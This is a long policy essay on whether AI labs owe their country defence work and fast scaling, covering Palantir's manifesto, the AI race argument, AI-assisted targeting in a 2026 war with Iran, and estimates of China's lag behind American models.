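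This is clearest for fair play, which obliges each party to do its share under the rules that everyone else follows. American law requires companies to pay tax, part of which funds the armed forces. It does not ordinarily require a bank or a film studio to work for the army, so a lab that declines such work is doing as much as those companies are. But in the sixth of its 22 points, Palantir proposes universal national service and asks the country to consider giving up its all-volunteer force. If every citizen had to serve, an engineer who refused would be leaving their share to others.

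Karp and Zamiska's strongest reply would be that soldiers risk their lives, and that paying taxes does not match this. But with a volunteer army, very few people make this sacrifice, and the reply would apply to everyone who does not enlist, including most of Palantir's staff.

People who think AI companies owe their country a debt could also say that technology companies pay too little tax. A lab that spends more than it earns owes little corporate income tax, and the immediate write-offs in the 2025 tax law reduce the bill for companies building data centres. Moynihan's *Power without accountability* notes that the industry also benefits from grants, tax subsidies and contracts. These are good reasons to ask whether the tax rules are fair. They would justify a larger payment to the Treasury, which Congress could spend on defence or anything else.

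Sometimes the parties agree in advance on what will be owed. Stanford owned the patent on Google's original search method and licensed it in return for shares, which it later sold for about $336 million. American law lets universities own inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps the right to use them without paying royalties. If the government had wanted military service from companies later built on those inventions, it could have asked for it when it set those terms.

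*Palantir's Manifesto Is a Return to American Tradition*, published in The American Mind, defends Palantir by citing the Virginia Company, which settled a colony for profit under a royal charter, and the many corporations that early American states chartered to build bridges and canals. Those companies had public duties, but their charters gave them privileges in exchange. A modern lab has no such bargain with the state unless it signs a contract, so these examples don't fully support the article's conclusion.

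Karp wrote in an earlier Washington Post op-ed that elected representatives and judges should decide public policy, not engineers who run global businesses. Michael Posner wrote in Forbes that obeying the law is "necessary but insufficient", and that companies choose their customers and must answer for the harm that follows. In his moral-debt argument, Karp also says companies owe more than obedience to the law, but he and Posner disagree about what the extra duty is. For Posner, it could be a reason to refuse a government agency as a customer.

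### Why defence work

If a lab does owe its country more than taxes and obedience to the law, it could meet that obligation in many ways, and Karp and Zamiska need a reason why it should do so through defence work.

Hudson (2026), who teaches at the Bush School of Government and Public Service, accepts that Silicon Valley owes a huge debt. She thinks the companies should settle it by ending the harm they do when they fight regulation, damage children's education, use up resources and take creative work. She also argues that a company cannot settle a debt by profiting from defence contracts. Pedersen thinks they should build better tools for nurses and repair water systems. A lab might also spend more on safety research, train workers whose jobs its products threaten, or lend engineers to a tax office. LaForge thinks the country's real shortage is of public capacity, and he proposes more federal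 research and better-staffed agencies.

Karp and Zamiska complain in their book that medical breakthroughs and education reform had to wait while engineers built photo-sharing and food-delivery apps. This makes it harder to argue that AI companies can serve their country only through defence work. A lab that helped to cure a common cancer would have served the country by the standard in that passage.

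Hudson's complaint about profit is not decisive, since soldiers, doctors and judges all do their duty for a salary. Still, one would expect a duty to require some sacrifice at least occasionally. A lab would make such a sacrifice if it accepted worse terms than a bank would offer, or sold the army a product that it could have kept for a richer customer.

The best reason for defence is that everything else depends on it. Hospitals and schools do not work well in a country that has lost a war, and if American forces lack good software, companies that can write it are unusually well placed to help. This argument is strong where only those companies can fill the gap, but its weight depends on how serious the military threat is and what is causing the gap. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (Dessauer, 2025), a sympathetic review of the book, retells a story from the first Gulf War, when procurement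 rules kept the air force from buying a $20 commercial radio for its fighter jets even though the seller was willing.

It is also unclear whether the industry is avoiding government work now. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) calls the claim that Silicon Valley shuns such work a "brazen falsehood", because every large technology company works with the US government and together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. Karp and Zamiska have a stronger case about some employees, who have protested against such contracts at Google and Microsoft.

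A debt to their country does not by itself oblige AI companies to scale quickly, because most of the work of adapting a model to military needs has little to do with training a larger one. A duty to scale quickly also depends on the argument that the country is in an AI race.

### A lab that says no

Imagine a lab in San Francisco that pays all the tax it owes and obeys the law, including export controls. It sells its models to hospitals and banks. The army asks it to help plan supply routes, and the lab declines because its staff don't want to do military work. It doesn't lobby against the army or try to stop other companies from taking the job. Has it failed in a duty to its country?

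| Theory | Verdict on the lab | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | It owes some return, but not this particular one | A pattern of taking public help and never giving anything back |
| Fair play (Hart and Rawls) | It has done its share by following the common rules | A fair law that requires everyone to serve |
| Fair play for essential goods (Klosko) | It must help to pay for security, and does so through tax | A shortage of security that tax money cannot fix |
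| Fair play only for accepted benefits (Simmons) | It owes at most a fair share in return for benefits it sought or knowingly took | A grant or licence with a condition of military service |
| Consent (Nozick) | It owes nothing that it has not agreed to | A signed contract |
| National need (Lonsdale) | It should help if the army needs its skills | Other suppliers who can do the job as well |
| Moral debt (Karp and Zamiska) | It has failed to do its part in the nation's defence | Other defence work that it agrees to do |

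A lab's reason for declining could also matter. If the lab thought a particular war was unjust, the theories under which it owes help would have less force, because a debt to a country is not usually a reason to help it do wrong. Palantir's seventh point is that citizens can keep debating a war while giving their soldiers whatever they need. This is reasonable for equipment that mainly protects soldiers, but less so for a system that chooses targets, because its supplier contributes to the acts being debated. Dessauer asks when refusing to cooperate with the government is itself patriotic, and notes that the book does not fully explore the tension between duty and conscience.

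### Palantir's own interest

The most common objection to Karp and Zamiska is that their company earns money from the duty they advocate. Ujasusi (2026), an intelligence-analysis site, reports that Palantir's revenue rose 56% in 2025 to $4.475 billion. By its figures, the company's federal contracts grew from $541 million in 2024 to $970 million in 2025, and an agreement with the US Army could be worth up to $10 billion over a decade. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) called the book little more than a recruitment brochure. Karp is open about the connection, and LaForge quotes him telling investors in February 2025 that what is good for America will be "very good for Palantir".

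This does not show that the argument is wrong, just as Nvidia's profits did not settle the dispute over chip sales. A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people believe that every home should have one, but the belief is still correct. The critics have interests as well. Pedersen, who wants engineers to repair cities, runs a company that makes street-cleaning robots, and he says openly that it competes with Palantir for the same people.

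The motive may also be less simple than the objection suggests. The Spectator Australia's *The Palantir manifesto doesn’t go far enough* (2026) observes that a company that wants government contracts has a reason to stay politically neutral, since another party may win the next election. Palantir also took military work when much of Silicon Valley looked down on it, and it took on Project Maven after Google left.

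An interest does matter when readers have to take somebody's word for something. Outsiders can check the history of Fairchild themselves, but they can't easily check how well a classified targeting system works or how badly the army needs it, so Palantir's testimony on those questions deserves some discount. The third premise also deserves a hard look because, out of all the ways to repay a country, the one it proposes is the one Palantir sells.

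Lonsdale deals with this more openly than Karp and Zamiska. He admits that anyone with a large stake in defence companies has at least a slight incentive to favour confrontation, and says he has seen it many times. He thinks such people should promote better technology without pushing the country towards war, which is for citizens and their representatives to decide. He also asks how long founders should hold large stakes in these companies and who should sit on the boards. He says he aims to build companies up and then sell them "into good hands".

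## The argument that a lead in AI makes a nation strong

A lab that accepts a debt to its country still has to decide how fast to build. The race argument, which answers that it should scale fast, needs five premises:

1. A lead in AI gives a country military and economic power.
2. A rival state would use that power badly.
3. Fast scaling by private labs secures the lead for their own country.
4. The country gains more from the lead than it loses through the danger that fast scaling adds.
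5. Labs ought to do what serves their country this well, so they ought to scale fast.

Few supporters state all five. The first two create the urgency, because a lab would have no national reason to hurry if a lead gave little power or if a rival would use it harmlessly.

### Five versions of the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), where he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to spread its AI abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his remedy as letting companies build aggressively without government interference and letting open-source AI spread without barriers. He ended with "We win, they lose",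 as Fortune (2023) reported. Open-source AI fits that slogan poorly because China can download it too.

Altman asked much more of governments in his July 2024 op-ed: better security, far more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international norms for developing AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes his claim that "there is no third option" between a democratic and an authoritarian AI. But a world in which both blocs have good models looks like a third option, and that is roughly the world of 2026. Altman also wrote that technologists with a lead have a responsibility to help build a more democratic world, which is close to the fifth premise.

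Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the fullest version of this argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*, also in 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it, and that a lead of a year or two, perhaps even of months, could be decisive. But he wants a large lead partly so that America can give up some of it for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, according to Lawfare.

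Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the 2026 debate over AI with the early arguments over nuclear weapons. He thinks clever people then favoured policies that weakened America and doomed millions behind the Iron Curtain. He worries less about labs that build slowly than about labs that limit how the government uses what they have built. He believes these limits help the Chinese Communist Party.

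Amodei accepts the first two premises but not the conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wants labs to improve their models more slowly. However, Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he supports limits on chip exports and better protection against theft. A country can keep its lead by slowing its rival, so even someone who badly wants that lead need not want labs to hurry.

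In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His reason assumes, without support, that a lead in AI makes a nation strong.

These people also disagree about whether the race has an end. Aschenbrenner thinks the first country to reach superintelligence could gain a permanent advantage. In that case, a few months could matter more than almost anything else. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and expects a continuing contest. In such a contest, a country that falls behind one year may recover the next, though it could suffer serious harm in between.

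### How a lead might win a war

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and aircraft. He argues that billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give a country as large an advantage. He thinks it could even let that country find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines.

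The comparison omits some of the reasons the coalition won that war. The coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and its soldiers had trained for years with weapons their countries had already bought in large numbers. A superintelligent model might design a better missile quickly, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build them, so his conclusion depends on automated factories as well as automated research. By his own account, China is better than the United States at building things. It added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

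In a similar thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines is first deployed, the field could then advance further than it otherwise would have over the submarines' whole planned life. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. They also wrote in February 2026 that AI could not yet change the foundations of a nation's power, or that nobody had found out how to make it do so.

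### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used generative AI on a large scale in combat for the first time, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

The military has said fairly little on the record. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson (2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*) that AI tools screened incoming data and suggested points of interest but did not make targeting decisions. He would not name the tools or their makers.

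Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources, who told Manson that American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence, and that Anthropic's Claude was one of the language models installed on it. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the Washington Post's account, in which Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source told the Post that this had turned weeks of planning into near-real-time decisions. In June a senior Pentagon official claimed that American forces had also used xAI's Grok, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). These accounts are plausible, but several rely on the same few people, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified system.

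The most useful outside evidence on speed comes from before the war, when Georgetown University researchers studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. They found that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That saving fits the pace of the attack on Iran, in which American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the joint force was so large that nobody outside the military can tell how many of those strikes depended on AI.

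The strikes did not bring a clear victory. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the strikes hit 13,000 targets within a month. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that braved the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because finding targets faster is an advantage only if destroying them gets the country what it wants.

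Faster targeting can also spread mistakes faster. On the first day of the war a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit the school, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, and people who knew of the findings blamed out-of-date coordinates. In March Manson found no indication of whether AI played a role. Later press reports blamed excessive reliance on AI, among other failings, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such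 errors, and that the main question is whether anyone checks the results.

Independent evidence from an earlier campaign is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had made strikes safer. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

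The war with Iran is also a poor guide to a contest with China. The United States had far more firepower than Iran with or without AI, and Iran has no frontier lab. The war therefore cannot show how much a lead of some months would help against a country with models nearly as good and more factories.

### The NSA and Mythos

Cyberattacks are a better example for supporters of the race argument, because they don't require building a factory. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, was allowed to keep using it after the government banned Anthropic's products.

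*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems without Mythos. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving it up would amount to "unilateral disarmament". John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, thought it reasonable to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

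All of this comes from officials, some of whom were defending their access to the tool. They have published no results, and the tests on foreign networks were still going on in August. The public evidence is about defence. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but outsiders can check Firefox's published fixes much more easily than they can check a secret test.

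Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. This is probably the clearest case of a short lead being useful, because the country that gets the model first can repair its systems before a rival can attack them with a similar one. But the repairs protect only the organisations that install them, so a water company still running old software a year later would gain nothing from America's lead.

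### Ding's argument for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) why some countries rose during past industrial revolutions and others fell behind. He thinks diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, generally matters more to a nation's power than dominating the newest, fastest-growing industry. A common explanation is that countries get ahead through such dominance, which lets them take most of the profits.

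His argument applies to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. They keep improving for decades, have uses in almost every industry, and bring their full benefit only after firms change their other equipment and habits to suit them. The country that adopts such a technology most widely gains the most, even if others invented much of it. Wide adoption takes many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

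Ding tests this on three periods:

- In the first industrial revolution, he attributes Britain's rise more to the spread of machinery across many trades than to its dominance in cotton.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production through its factories.
- In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

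If AI follows this pattern, a country gains rather little from having the best model in a given month. It matters more whether the country's hospitals, factories and armed forces can use a good one. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, made a similar point about armies to Pruet and colleagues, saying that you can't eat even a splendid feast "if your jaw is wired shut".

The main objection is that AI, unlike electricity, can help install itself. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it may soon do much of the research that improves it. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. A Pentagon official has claimed that the department integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. But a headquarters also has to decide who may act on a model's advice, who checks it and what to do when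 it is wrong, and that takes longer than installing the model. The school in Minab suggests what can happen when nobody does this well.

So far, the figures for 2026 fit Ding's history better than Aschenbrenner's forecast. Capital spending by the biggest technology companies is rising steeply, but their customers are adopting AI more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect from AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. On the Census Bureau's broader question about American firms, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

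Software firms, which adopted AI early, show a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Evidently, something besides writing code was also holding these products back.

The gains could still grow. Early factory owners got little from electricity when they just replaced one big steam engine with one big motor, and much more once they redesigned the factory. But the small gains so far mean that leading in AI models does not yet give America a lead in wealth.

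### Who gains from the growth

Building data centres adds to economic activity even if the AI inside them never earns a profit, because chip designers, construction firms, power suppliers and landowners get paid first. Part of the money leaves the United States, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and imported equipment does not count as American production.

The labs' investors hope to gain later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is an estimate of what all possible customers might spend, not of what one company will earn. Customers could also gain a great deal if competition keeps AI cheap and they learn to use it well.

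Workers have less reason for confidence. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* says that Meta, Amazon and Salesforce laid off thousands of people while arguing that AI could take over their work. Companies cut jobs for many reasons, and AI may be the explanation investors prefer. Still, people who lose their jobs this way will probably not feel that national strength makes up for it.

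The same article collects several polls from 2026. The article is hostile to the build-out, but the polls come from established organisations:

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pew | 50% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| Gallup | 71% oppose building AI data centres in their area |
| Quinnipiac | Only people earning $200,000 or more think AI does more good than harm in daily life |
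| Reuters/Ipsos | About three in four think AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm |

The Gallup figure does not show that Americans want their country to fall behind, because people can oppose a data centre nearby and still want plenty of them elsewhere. But every data centre has to be near somebody. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who faces local opposition to a nine-gigawatt project in Box Elder County, Utah, said that people who want China to take over American democracy should "just stop building data centers". He ignored the fact that the residents' choice concerns one very large site and its effects on the place where they live.

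Public opinion matters to the first premise as well as to fairness. Anthropic counts political stability as one of four fronts in the competition with China, alongside model quality, adoption at home and sales abroad. A build-out that angers voters may weaken the country on that front while strengthening it on another.

### What a rival would do with a lead

The race argument is nearly always about China, and the evidence for the second premise is strongest there. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, inform on and arrest others, and sometimes those people refuse. Powerful AI could replace them. Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that a leader with perfectly obedient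 robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt, so a dictatorship could become permanent. He objects to this because he wants societies to remain free enough to find and correct their mistakes, not because he thinks American values are superior. He says he doesn't know which values are right.

This is a powerful reason to fear AI in a dictator's hands, but a weaker reason to want an American lead. A government does not need the world's best model to spy on its own citizens, and one that is a year out of date may work very well. An American lead would help people in Xinjiang only if it kept useful AI away from Beijing or gave Washington the power to change how Beijing treats them. Anthropic says that a lead would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states, but a superpower is unlikely to negotiate away control over its population.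 The lead might do more for people in third countries, whose governments could otherwise buy Chinese surveillance systems.

Amodei worries more about harm abroad. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI, but replies that Amodei has left out most of the steps between AI and military dominance. A country could lead in language models, robotics, cyber defence or the number of factories that use AI without leading in all of them. Drones also require minerals, components, energy, engineers and supply lines. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect, stop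 or recover from.

He is right about that passage, in which Amodei goes from a lead in AI to domination in one sentence. Other versions of the argument fill in some of the steps. Aschenbrenner's steps go from automated research to new weapons to robot factories. Anthropic's are more modest, and begin with DeepSeek models that the Chinese army already uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The shortest route is through cyberattacks. Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration without any lead in AI, so they already have the intention and some of the ability. A better model could make the next attack much more damaging.

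China is strong in manufacturing, so if its labs designed a better drone, its factories could probably mass-produce it sooner than American factories could. A Chinese lead might therefore harm America more than an American lead of the same size would help it. This supports the second premise, but it also suggests that some of the money now spent on larger models might protect America better if spent on factories.

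Some critics think the threat from China is just a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Common Dreams calls the threat a "performative manipulation" and considers surveillance by Americans a greater danger to American democracy. Lobbying may well explain why so many speeches jump from "lead" to "domination", but it is no reason to dismiss the repression in Xinjiang or the intrusions into the power grid.

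The critics' concern about surveillance at home is harder to answer. Karp has said that Americans "will have far fewer rights" if their country is not in the lead. That may be true, but a lead would not protect those rights by itself. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone who held superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He hopes the American constitution would be enough to stop them.

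## Whether faster scaling widens a country's lead

Even if a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, American labs have a national reason to hurry only if hurrying keeps China further behind, which is the third premise of the race argument. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that thinks America has room to slow down, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

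The leading country's capability lead is how much better its models are than a follower's, and its time lead is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If two cars stay thirty seconds apart, the gap between them is about 400 metres at 50 km/h and 800 metres at 100 km/h. Faster scaling could likewise make America's models much better than China's without adding much to its time lead.

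### How far behind China is

Most of the careful estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattack skills, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software, science and mathematics.

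| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
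| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models overall | About 6 months |

Some of the differences come from which models are compared. Epoch's figure for 2026 compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. The open models are a fair stand-in for Chinese models, because the best open models are Chinese, and Alibaba's best closed model in Epoch's data scored slightly below the best open one.

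The estimated lag also depends on the statistical test. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. This test is generous to the open model, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher central score, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

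CAISI estimates a longer lag partly because it uses tests that developers have not seen. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then looks for an older American model of similar ability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found that V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on a public mathematics competition, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That is a reasonable worry about a government body, although CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance.

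The lag AISI found varies with the length of the task. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities. It also does not know whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

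A single model can be ahead in one skill and far behind in another. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of software that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered the skill that worries security officials most, exploiting software flaws. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

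A small gap in benchmark scores can also hide a large gap in ability. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. But the scores were 83.4 and 81.1, and when models can already solve most of a test, even a much more capable model may score only slightly higher.

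The newest figures support the opposite conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, but that is a guess about the effect of tighter chip rules and better defences against copying, which nobody has measured yet.

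Measures of the gap show different trends. AISI's cyber gap, which was between 6 and 10 months in 2025, has since narrowed. CAISI's chart shows the overall gap widening, and the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant in the spring. The safest reading is that China has stayed about half a year behind, with no clear change in that lag despite an enormous American build-out.

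### How a follower gains from the leader's work

Spillover, the progress a follower gains from the leader's work, probably explains much of why the time lead is so short. It reaches Chinese labs by several routes.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every Chinese lab could use it. American labs now publish much less about their best models, but rivals also benefit from knowing that an approach works. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. DeepSeek released a competing model, R1, about four months later and described its method, which American labs could then learn from.

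Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, though less of it seems to leave the country this way than people fear. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.

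American open-weight models once gave Chinese developers a great deal to build on, but they now offer leading Chinese labs little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 on Epoch's index, below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about 152. Some American companies now benefit from Chinese open models too. The coding company Cursor built its own model on one, according to The Decoder.

To distil a model, a lab sends it huge numbers of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This costs much less than discovering the same methods independently. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Decoder reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model too.

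Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's count of messages does not show how much Alibaba's models learned from them. The messages would break Anthropic's rules whatever their purpose, because it no longer serves Chinese-owned companies. Distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results, since American labs block many hacking requests, leaving fewer answers of that kind to copy. Another possible explanation is that the company concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

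Researchers reckon that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind, twice the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese labs four times as many chips. That estimate is plausible, but 80,000 Hours goes too far in attributing the whole difference to distillation. Published research and DeepSeek's skill at getting more out of fewer chips would also shorten the lag, and the three effects are hard to separate.

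**Theft.** The public evidence of theft mostly concerns trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Stealing a model's weights would be far more damaging, because the thief would immediately have a working copy. Little is publicly known about whether anyone has stolen weights from a leading lab. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since labs may not notice a theft and have reasons to keep quiet if they do.

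### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Chips are the best-documented route to a wider lead. China cannot buy the Dutch machines that make the most advanced chips, and it is short of the fast memory those chips need. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip will perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. So Chinese labs depend heavily on American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

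Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have mattered less than one might expect, because Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying them. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits. Others turned to smugglers. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

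Renting chips was the biggest route, since the export rules long restricted where a chip could go but not who could use it remotely. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with it. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of chips in Norway.

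Export controls seem to work where governments enforce them. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The American rule of November 2026 against remote use is too recent to judge, but there are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region. Controls may also speed up American labs as well as slow Chinese ones, because chips kept from China can go to other buyers, and Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next.

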